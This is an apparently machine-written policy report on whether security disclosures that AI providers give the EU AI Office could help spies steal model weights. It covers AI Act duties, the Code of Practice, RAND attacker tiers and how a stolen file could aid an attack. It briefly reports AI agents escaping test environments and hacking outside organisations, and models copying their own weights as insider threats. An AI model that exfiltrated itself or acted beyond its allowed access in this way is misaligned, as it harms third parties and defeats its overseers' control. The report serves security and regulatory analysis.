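# The EU AI Office as an espionage target for AI providers' security details

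## The AI Office and the security files of AI companies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its authority comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a provider. Providers of the most capable models must protect them from theft and satisfy the Office that they do. As a result, the Commission holds information about how some leading AI companies protect their most valuable property. A foreign intelligence service that failed to break into one of those companies might try the Commission instead.

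Nobody has publicly reported that a spy or hacker took a provider's information from the AI Office. The concern is that this could happen, and that companies may already be withholding information from the Office because of the risk.

The security information that providers give the AI Office has no official collective name. It includes their reports, their answers to formal questions, what they tell officials in meetings and what they disclose after an incident. "Security file" is a convenient label for all of it, though the material may not be in one document or one place.

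### Why a state would steal a model

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly on thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Even a very large model fits on a handful of ordinary storage drives. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without having paid for the training.

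A state might want a copy of a model because it lacks the chips, engineers or time to train an equally good one. The stolen copy would run on the state's own machines, where the provider cannot watch for misuse or cut off access. With some further training, the state could also remove the refusals that stop the public version from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. The provider has no real remedy after the theft because it cannot recall the copy.

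Stolen model weights have limited value because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and the model is soon outdated as its provider releases better ones. Some companies publish their weights, so no one needs to steal them. The incentive for theft is strongest for the newest models whose weights remain secret.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026, that the Office's first formal questions to providers were above all about how companies reduce risk, so that neither humans nor AI can steal the model. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could in principle copy the weights out, with or without a human directing it.

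### Where the Office sits

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Act's definition, reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, makes the Office a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office is Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, according to a recruitment call from the European Commission (2026), and its staff work in Brussels. A provider that shares security details with the Office is therefore sharing them with the Commission, so the Commission's secrecy rules and its record against intruders bear directly on the provider's risk.

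Only part of the Office deals with providers' security. The European Commission counts more than 125 staff in six units, including one for robotics research. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a total of 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) reports that the two units handling compliance and the risks of the most advanced models had 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

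A small team can keep secrets more easily because few people need to read any one file. But the Office is expanding, and the Commission's recruitment call offers one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. Hiring on these terms would mean more people reading the files and more turnover among them.

### The duty to secure the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for its highest tier of general-purpose models, those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules, the Act presumes a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic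 steps). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The duty applies wherever the provider has its headquarters, so it covers American companies that offer such models in Europe.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the Office. It places any information the Commission obtains, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rule in Article 78.

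Much of the difficulty over security files arises because Article 55 does not say what counts as "adequate" security. Measures that would stop a criminal gang might not stop a state, and the Office cannot tell which kind a provider has without learning something about them. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the provider's own assurance.

### The Code of Practice

Most large providers rely on the Code of Practice to interpret Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Providers that sign it agree, among other things, to describe their security measures to the AI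 Office in a Model Report.

The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here. Meta is not on the list, and Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School calls it the most prominent large provider to stay out.

Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing does not create a presumption of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute points out; under Article 55, only a European harmonised standard would do that. Signatories do get lighter scrutiny, since the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that does not sign has to prove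 compliance by other means. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will need to give more detail. At least on paper, then, a provider cannot keep its defences private by refusing to sign.

### What the Commission can demand

The Office has a range of increasingly severe powers to enforce these duties. It has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

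The AI Office can begin with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request can cover the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Article 55, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That wording is broad enough to include network diagrams or the results of a simulated break-in, provided the Commission can argue that it needs them. The request must state its purpose and specify what the provider has to supply.

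If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the AI Board first and allows it to appoint outside experts. The Commission can request access through an API, the interface by which one program uses another, or other technical means, including source code. The same article lets it investigate systemic risks even when a provider's paperwork is in order.

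The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55, which covers cybersecurity. Read literally, the clause does not let the Commission tell a provider to fix its cybersecurity. The Commission could still request mitigation measures if an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Mitigation, the milder option, requires an evaluation, which means collecting still more information.

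Behind all of this stand fines, whose ceiling commentators report differently. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, sets one maximum: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to four kinds of conduct, if intentional or negligent:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
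- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access to the model for an evaluation

Under Article 101, a company that gives an incomplete answer about its defences faces the same maximum fine as a company whose defences are inadequate. Christoph describes a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access, but the article contains no such tier. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase it.

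According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has been receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and these dialogues are its preferred first step. Security files therefore began to accumulate a year before anyone could compel providers to add to them.

The Office soon began to compel disclosure, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 obligations. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know about cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure.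 She did not name the recipients, and said that some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

By October the Office had another reason to ask AI companies about their security. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Investigators are likely to examine how each company contains its own systems, which overlaps with how it protects them from theft.

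### The argument in six premises

The worry about security files is really a chain of claims, and people who share the worry do not always hold all of them. Laid out in order, they are:

1. Usable detail about providers' defences reaches the Commission.
2. That detail would help a thief.
3. A capable thief could take it from the Commission.
4. The existing protections do not close that gap.
5. Providers therefore disclose less.
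6. The Office can therefore verify less.

Premises 1 to 3 concern facts, premise 4 concerns law, and premises 5 and 6 concern incentives. They need different kinds of evidence.

The concern holds only if all of the factual claims are true. If providers send the Commission only general assurances, a thief would gain little even from a successful break-in. If they send details that any competent attacker could work out anyway, a break-in would be embarrassing but do little other harm. The Commission has said what subjects it asks about, but neither it nor the providers have published the answers. The evidence that the Commission's own systems are vulnerable is firmer, because hackers got into some of them in 2026. That breach does not show that a thief could reach the AI Office's files.

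The legal claim concerns rules on who may see a file, how officials must store it, and what happens to someone who leaks it. These rules bind officials and experts but not foreign intelligence services, so their value against espionage depends on whether they force the Commission to handle the files in ways that make them hard to steal.

The claim about disclosure depends only partly on the points before it. A company's security chief who believes the Commission leaks will advise saying less, whether or not the belief is right. But companies have many other reasons to say little to a regulator, such as trade secrets, legal liability and the effort of writing things down, so a thin report is weak evidence that a company feared spies. It would be better evidence if a provider gave the risk of theft as its reason, or shared more once the Commission offered a safer way to do so.

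Whether receiving less detail weakens the Office's verification depends on what the Office could do with that detail. An official who cannot test a company's account of its network learns little more from forty pages than from four. The Office might learn more, and keep less in Brussels that could be stolen, by inspecting the defences on the company's premises or sending an expert the company trusts.

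## What providers must tell the Commission about their security

Article 55 does not list what providers must tell the AI Office about their security, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) did so in the safety and security chapter they drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A signatory gives the Office a Framework covering the whole company, a Model Report before it releases a model, and a report on any serious incident. The Office can then demand further information.

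### The Framework

The Safety and Security Framework is the signatory's policy for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It needs only a "high-level description" of the signatory's measures. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reads this phrase as covering Commitments 2 to 6 of the Code. Commitment 6 concerns security, so on this reading the Framework must cover security, though not in depth.

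In its Framework, the signatory sorts model capabilities into tiers, outlines the security it would need on reaching each one, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Framework must also describe who is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for checking that the whole arrangement works. Job titles would probably be enough, since the Code's examples are posts such as Head of Research and Chief Risk Officer.

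The company must give the Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of approving it, and to every update on the same terms. It must also review the Framework at least once a year and record any times it broke its own rules. That record might be more revealing than the Framework, but the Code does not require the company to submit it.

### The Model Report

Most of the security detail belongs in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must describe:

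- its Security Goal
- "all security mitigations implemented"
- how those measures meet the Security Goal, and how far they follow international standards or guidance such as the think tank RAND's report on securing model weights
- why any substitute for a measure on the Code's own list does the same job

The Report must also outline any new security measures the company plans for its next models.

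The Security Goal names the attackers that the company means to keep out. These must cover insiders, which under the Code include AI models, and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define these external threats as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Under this definition, the attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

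A well-run criminal group fits this definition. A large intelligence service has far more people, money and time, but the Code does not name states. It covers them only as "other expected threat actors", which the signatory must identify based on what its models can do now and are likely to do later. Even a one-sentence Security Goal could therefore reveal whether the company claims it can stop a state.

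Measure 7.4 also calls for any available reports from outside security reviews. Such a report could be the most sensitive item in the file, because reviewers are paid to find weaknesses. But there may not be one, because the Code calls for outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the largest providers may well judge theirs adequate. Existing confidentiality agreements take priority, so a company can leave out findings that its contract with the reviewer keeps secret. The measure does not cover tests by the company's own staff.

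### Redactions and updates

A signatory may redact its Model Report only if national security laws that apply to the signatory require it. An American company could rely on American law, because the exception is not limited to European law. Trade secrets do not justify redaction, because the Code deals with them by placing everything the Office receives under the AI Act's confidentiality rule. The Framework must also be unredacted, with no exception for national security. Neither rule prevents a company from writing these documents vaguely.

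The signatory may publish a shorter version of the Report, and must do so where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove anything from this version that would undermine its security measures. The drafters evidently thought that a full Report could contain such material, but this does not establish whether the Reports companies have sent contain any.

The Office normally receives the Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report straight away. In the interim report, the company must explain why it judged the risks acceptable, but it need not describe its security measures. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office learns how the company protects it.

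For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must update the Report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, even if its security has. It can also skip one if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. A serious incident or a near miss can require an earlier update.

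Each update comes with a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. Anyone with several versions could trace how the company's account of its defences had changed. But the latest version might be out of date if the company had rebuilt its defences without changing the model.

### What a full description would contain

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the security measures a signatory should have, which gives a fair idea of what the Report has to describe. The table lists the main measures. The right-hand column contains inferences about the details a company would add if it described each measure fully. The Code does not expressly require any of these details.

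| Part of the company's security | Measures in Appendix 4 | What a full description might add |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable storage devices, regular software updates | The products in use and how long known flaws stay open |
| Stored and running weights | A register of every device and place that holds weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted entry to data centres | The register itself, the sites and the people who can release an encryption key |
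| Software with access to the weights | Permission only for the people and programs that need it, security reviews, limits on output | The accounts with permission and the size of the limits |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models from other systems | How far the checks go and which contractors they miss |
| Testing and response | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, integrity tests of staff, intrusion detection | What the testers found and when the response team is on duty |

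Some of these measures are specific to AI. For example, output limits restrict how quickly data can leave a system that has access to the weights. A large model's weights are so large that a low limit could force a thief to spend weeks copying them, giving the company time to notice. The Code also calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold them. While the model is running, the company should use "confidential computing" where appropriate, which means processing the weights in a sealed part of the hardware that other software cannot read.

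Appendix 4 is public, so a spy can guess that a signatory encrypts its weights without seeing the Commission's copy of its Model Report. The Report adds to public knowledge mainly where the signatory had a choice. Several measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate". A signatory can also phase in protections as its models become more capable, or replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A signatory that follows the list can in principle confirm this in a line, but one that departs from it has to explain and justify its own design, so the most informative passages are likely to be about unusual defences.

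### How much detail is enough

Measure 7.3 requires "a description" of the security measures but does not specify how detailed it should be. The entries below show the difference that the level of detail makes for one control, the encryption of stored weights. The entries and the company are invented.

A thin entry might read:

> We encrypt the weights of our unreleased models in storage and in transit, and we store the keys securely.

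A medium entry would explain how the control works:

> We encrypt stored weights with 256-bit keys. Each key stays on a Trusted Platform Module in the server that holds the weights. Two members of the security team must approve any decryption outside normal operation. The system logs each approval, and a separate team reviews the logs every week.

A full entry would add the particulars, including the faults:

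> The weights are on 14 servers at two sites, which Annex C lists by address and serial number. Six engineers can approve a decryption, and Annex D gives their names. Only two of them work nights. Four servers at the second site run old firmware that cannot be checked for tampering, and we will replace them by March. In a simulated attack in June, our testers persuaded the help desk to reset one approver's login. The help desk now calls the approver back before any reset.

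The thin entry adds almost nothing to Appendix 4. An official could use the medium entry to judge whether the design is sound, but not whether the company follows it. The full entry contains evidence that the control works and details of where and when it works badly.

A company could argue that any of the three entries is "a description". The thin entry would be the hardest to defend, because the Report must also show how the measures meet the Security Goal, and an assurance that the keys are secure does little to show that. The medium entry seems to satisfy the Code, which does not require serial numbers or the names of staff.

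Other parts of the chapter give the Office only limited help in asking for more. The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for a level of detail proportionate to the systemic risk. This suggests that the most capable models need the fullest reports, but the recitals do not define what a full report contains. Small and medium-sized companies may also provide less detail to reflect their size and capacity.

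Measure 10.1 requires more detail, but mostly on subjects other than security. Signatories must keep "a detailed description" of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety mitigations (such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests) and how it fits into larger systems, in case the Office requests it. The list does not mention security mitigations. Samwald and colleagues do not explain the omission, so it could be a deliberate attempt to keep sensitive detail out of reports or an oversight.

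The same measure does require signatories to keep track of their processes, measures and "key decisions" on reducing systemic risk, which includes security under the Code's glossary. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that nobody compels providers to disclose the choices behind their safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Measure 10.1 partly answers this complaint, because it lets the Office ask a signatory for its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a particular practice. But the company need not gather this material until the Office asks, so the Office has to know what to ask for.

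Biological risks, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, pose a similar problem. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks and what they tell the Office. As a result, the Office cannot easily compare one company's evaluations with another's. Security descriptions are likely to vary at least as much, since companies have an extra reason to be brief about them.

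### Models that need no security description

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Few thieves would bother to steal such a model when they could download a better one. As downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more of the models that companies keep private. The Code does not prescribe a test for which of two models is more capable.

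The exemption probably does little to reduce what the Office learns about providers' security. A frontier company still has to report on its best models, and it is likely to protect its older ones in much the same way. The AI Act itself does not contain this exemption, so the Office could still ask how a provider protects an exempt model.

### Incident reports

A Model Report describes how a company's defences should work. An incident report describes how they failed.

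If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Under the Code, such breaches include the copying of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. If the model's involvement seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, and it must include a root cause analysis with any "failures or circumventions" of the company's protections.

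While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send the Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks, adding whatever it has learned. The Office could therefore receive an account of a security weakness that is still open, although the company should have fixed it by the time of the final report. The company may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires.

The wording of these rules fits an AI agent breaking out of its test environment better than a theft of model weights, because the root cause analysis centres on the model's outputs and what led the model to produce them. If a thief copied the weights with a stolen password, the model would have produced no relevant output, and most of the useful information would be in the chain of events.

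An incident of the first kind happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require providers to report future incidents.

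Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests. The request to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. This is some evidence that companies do not volunteer everything the Office wants to know, but it concerns the agents' behaviour, so little can be inferred from it about how fully either company had described the protection of its weights.

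### What the Commission can obtain by compulsion

The Commission's legal powers reach beyond what the Code lists, and they also cover companies that never signed it.

The formal requests of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reported in French that, besides cybersecurity and physical protection, the Commission was interested in how developers act on outside recommendations about *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. If it meant security, an honest answer would probably mention weaknesses that outsiders had found. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

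The Commission can go much further when it evaluates a model itself. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Beyond the API and source code that the AI Act itself mentions, Article 2 of the regulation allows the Commission to demand:

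- internal access to the model
- access to its weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts it
- access to the state of the system during use, with the ability to inspect and change it

Access may extend to every level that the provider grants its own employees, and the list of forms of access is not exhaustive. The provider must also make sure that technical restrictions do not seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can have the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

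The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to ask for the weights when API access would be enough. Its decision must also specify the technical means and conditions of access. Evaluators could therefore work with the weights on the provider's own machines, without a copy going to the Commission.

The Commission could still learn a great deal about security from an evaluation of this kind. Someone with an engineer's account can see how staff log in, which systems connect to one another and which actions need approval. The account itself is also sensitive because, unlike a written description, it gives whoever controls it access to the company's systems.

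The Office may come to rely on closer access to providers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, and Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

A provider might also disclose security details in its own defence when the Commission hears it before deciding on a fine. The Commission limits the written response to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence and are proportionate in length. A company accused of weak security would have good reason to include network diagrams and test results in those annexes that it had not previously shared.

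The Commission can also learn about a company's defences from sources other than the company. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. If a former engineer used the tool to report that nobody had checked the weight register for a year, the report would become part of the security file even though the company had never recorded the lapse.

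## How a stolen security file could help an attacker

A security file does not contain the model's weights, so a spy who copied one from the Commission would still have to enter the provider's systems, reach the weights and copy them out before anyone stopped the transfer. An attack path is the series of steps that takes an attacker from outside a company to a copy of its weights. A stolen file would be part of an attack path if it made any step possible, easier or harder to notice.

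RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 attack vectors. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and a real operation usually combines several. The vector most like theft from a regulator is an attack on a vendor that holds the company's data, in which the attacker never touches the company's own network. A provider is in much the same position when it sends the Commission a Model Report, although the Commission is not a vendor.

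### The attackers

RAND divides attacks into five tiers according to the people, time and money behind them. It labels them OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
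| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few highest-priority operations |

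RAND still uses the tiers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprinted them unchanged. The Code of Practice's definition of a non-state attacker closely matches OC3, so a company whose Security Goal stops at that minimum does not claim to withstand OC4 or OC5.

A stolen security file is likely to matter most to OC4 attackers, who are good enough to use it but have a limited budget and about a year to succeed. An amateur could do little with it. An OC5 attacker might take it to save effort but could probably manage without it, since RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the level of security needed against OC5.

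### Finding the gaps

A company has to defend against every kind of attack because a thief needs only one that works. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so excellent network security does not help if an engineer takes a bribe or someone has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. An attacker without inside knowledge has to search for the weak area and may set off alarms in the process. A candid security file could let the attacker skip that search.

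A reader can infer what security measures a company lacks now from the planned measures in its Model Report, even if the report doesn't label these gaps as weaknesses. The company's reasons for replacing a listed measure with its own could be similarly useful to an attacker.

Some defences also work only while they are secret. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights, that alerts the security team when someone opens it. RAND advises companies to hide honeypots even from most of their employees and, at higher security levels, to run monitoring systems that most staff cannot see. But a company that took the Code's reporting rules literally would have to tell the Commission about its decoys, and they would not work against an attacker who had read that report. The loss might be small, since many of the experts RAND consulted considered honeypots ineffective.

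### Saving reconnaissance

Before an operation, attackers have to learn which products a company uses, who supplies them, where the important machines are and who can access them. A full security file could contain all of this information.

Supplier names would help an attacker because attackers often get in through suppliers. RAND cites reports that the people behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, first attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ went through a vendor to get into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. From there it could reach 366 companies.

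Product names help an attacker who already has a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The provider does not know about these flaws either, so it cannot report them, but an attacker who knows which software the provider runs can tell which zero-days are likely to work there.

Staff names could save even more time. For a company that wants to withstand OC3, RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Without the names, a recruiter for an intelligence service would have to find those few people among thousands of employees.

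The Commission might also hold a description of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. A thief would need to know the architecture to run the stolen weights, but RAND thinks a thief might be able to work it out from the weights, so the description would probably be helpful but not essential.

### Posing as the regulator

A spy could also use the correspondence in the file to impersonate the Commission, even without the technical content. The Commission's letters to a provider would reveal the officials' names, the case number, the deadline and which questions were still open. A forged request that included these details would be hard to tell from a real one, and the threat of a fine would pressure the provider to answer quickly.

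The people who deal with a regulator may also be easier to fool than the security team. Experts told RAND that some staff in legal departments and similar roles have special access to sensitive material, including encryption keys, for compliance or emergencies. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences and some of the departments with it have little technical expertise.

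There is little evidence of anyone using stolen regulatory files to impersonate a regulator. The nearest case is in *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion*, from WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water utilities. It reported a breach at the US cybersecurity agency CISA alongside an alert about phone scammers posing as CISA employees. WaterISAC did not connect the two, and the scammers would not have needed stolen files to claim to work for a well-known agency.

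Using the file to impersonate the Commission is probably the easiest misuse to prevent. WaterISAC told utilities to check a suspicious contact by calling CISA on its published number. A provider could check with the Commission in the same way, or agree with it in advance to accept requests through only one channel.

### Choosing the softest provider

A thief who broke into the Commission, rather than a single AI company, might find security files on several competitors, all following the headings of the same Code. A state that wanted any leading model could compare the files and attack the company with the weakest defences.

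This comparison needs less detail than the other uses do. An attacker could make part of it using only each company's Security Goal and its explanations for departing from the Code's list. Vague reports would therefore protect less against this use than against the others, unless every company was equally vague.

The advantage is still limited. The company with the weakest security may not have a model worth stealing, and a state that wants a particular model gains nothing from comparing companies' security. States with large intelligence services may not need to choose. RAND estimates that the leading ones can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, enough to target every major AI company.

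### Which details matter most, and for how long

The table ranks the kinds of detail a file might contain from least to most useful to an attacker. The ranking is a judgement that assumes the attacker gets only one kind of detail. The lifetimes are rough estimates.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Standard measures, such as encryption and multi-factor login | Very little, because Appendix 4 of the Code already lists them | Years |
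| Security Goal | Comparing companies | A year or more |
| Products and suppliers | Choosing tools and indirect routes | Months to years |
| Sites, network layout and location of the weights | Planning the route | Months to years |
| People with access to the weights | Choosing whom to recruit or deceive | Until they change jobs |
| Alarm settings and hidden defences | Avoiding detection | Until the company changes them |
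| Weaknesses in the basic design | Planning an operation around a gap | Months to years |
| Unpatched software flaw | Getting in directly | Days to weeks at a careful company |

An unpatched flaw is the most useful item to an attacker, but it is usually the first to lose its value. For a company that wants to withstand OC3, RAND suggests installing critical updates within two days on personal devices and within seven days on the systems that run its products. A company that kept to this schedule might well fix a flaw before a report mentioning it reached the AI Office. Some companies are slower. RAND recounts that the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer that could have been fixed more than two years earlier.

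A weakness in the basic design is probably more dangerous to have on file than one the company can fix quickly. If the weights share a network with less secure systems, the company may have to rebuild part of a data centre to separate them. An intelligence service could read about the problem in a Model Report, spend six months preparing an attack and find the problem still there.

The company could shorten these lifetimes by changing its alarm settings, moving its decoys and warning its staff, but only if it learned of the theft. RAND notes that most sophisticated hacking groups go undetected for years.

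### Kerckhoffs's principle

According to a well-known argument, the theft of a security file should not matter. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. By the same reasoning, a provider with sound security could give the Commission a full description without worrying about who else might read it, because the description would help a thief only if the security were already bad.

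The principle works for ciphers because only the key has to be secret. AES, the most widely used modern cipher, has a public design, but an attacker still faces about 10⁷⁷ possible keys in the 256-bit version, far too many to try. If someone steals the key, the owner can generate another in a fraction of a second and encrypt the data again. Publishing the design also makes the cipher safer, because specialists can look for faults before anyone relies on it.

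A company cannot restore its security after a leak by replacing a single key, as a cipher's user can. Its security depends partly on who has access, how they behave and where things are, and changing all of these would take months. Outsiders cannot test a company's network from a description as they can test a published cipher, so publication brings less benefit. Any large company also has known weaknesses it is still fixing at any given time, whereas a good cipher has no known practical weakness.

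RAND's recommendations reflect both sides of this argument. It advises companies with basic security to use standard products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws. It also wants outside testers to have the company's designs and code, which directly tests whether the defences hold against someone who knows how they work. But RAND recommends that companies that want to withstand OC4 treat details of the system protecting the weights as sensitive and not discuss them outside secure locations.

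RAND makes this recommendation only at the two highest of its five security levels, alongside many other measures. At the level meant for OC4, a company should also have four independent layers of defence, each designed to hold if the others fail. If it really has them, a stolen description of its security should not be enough to defeat that security.

Some systems come closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal than others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities for running models, with one-way data links and components mathematically proved to behave as specified. Publishing such a design should do little harm. But the facilities are too restrictive for general use, and a stolen file could still reveal the names and habits of the people who run them.

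The principle therefore applies much better to some parts of a security file than to others. A provider can usually explain how its encryption works, including how many people must approve a decryption, without helping a thief much. It has good reason to be more careful about disclosing who those people are, what sets off the alarms and which problems it hasn't fixed yet.

### The same facts from other sources

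An attacker might be able to learn the same details without the Commission's copy, so protecting that copy might not be enough to keep them secret. Job advertisements often name the products that a security team uses. Suppliers know what they installed, auditors know what they found, and employees know which rules their colleagues ignore. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the sources of an AI company's technical secrets, along with "elicitation", which means drawing facts out of someone in conversation. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or exploiting people as highly feasible for attackers in all five tiers.

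The objection is convincing for individual facts, such as the name of a supplier. It is weaker for the whole file because a company tries to prevent any one person from knowing everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the central principle for protecting technical secrets. An engineer who manages encryption keys may know nothing about the latest simulated attack, but a full Model Report would put information about both in one document.

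The file is also likely to be more reliable than an attacker's other sources, because a provider risks a fine for giving the Commission incorrect information. A job advertisement may be out of date, and a bribed employee may be mistaken or lying.

Stealing the file from the Commission might also be safer for a spy than approaching one of the provider's employees. An employee might report the approach to the company, but a theft from the Commission would not trigger any of the provider's alarms. The provider would have to rely on the Commission to notice the theft and tell it.

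A provider has less control over the Commission than over its suppliers. RAND recommends that any supplier with access to sensitive material be as secure as the provider. A provider can write that requirement into a contract, inspect the supplier and replace it, but it cannot choose its regulator.

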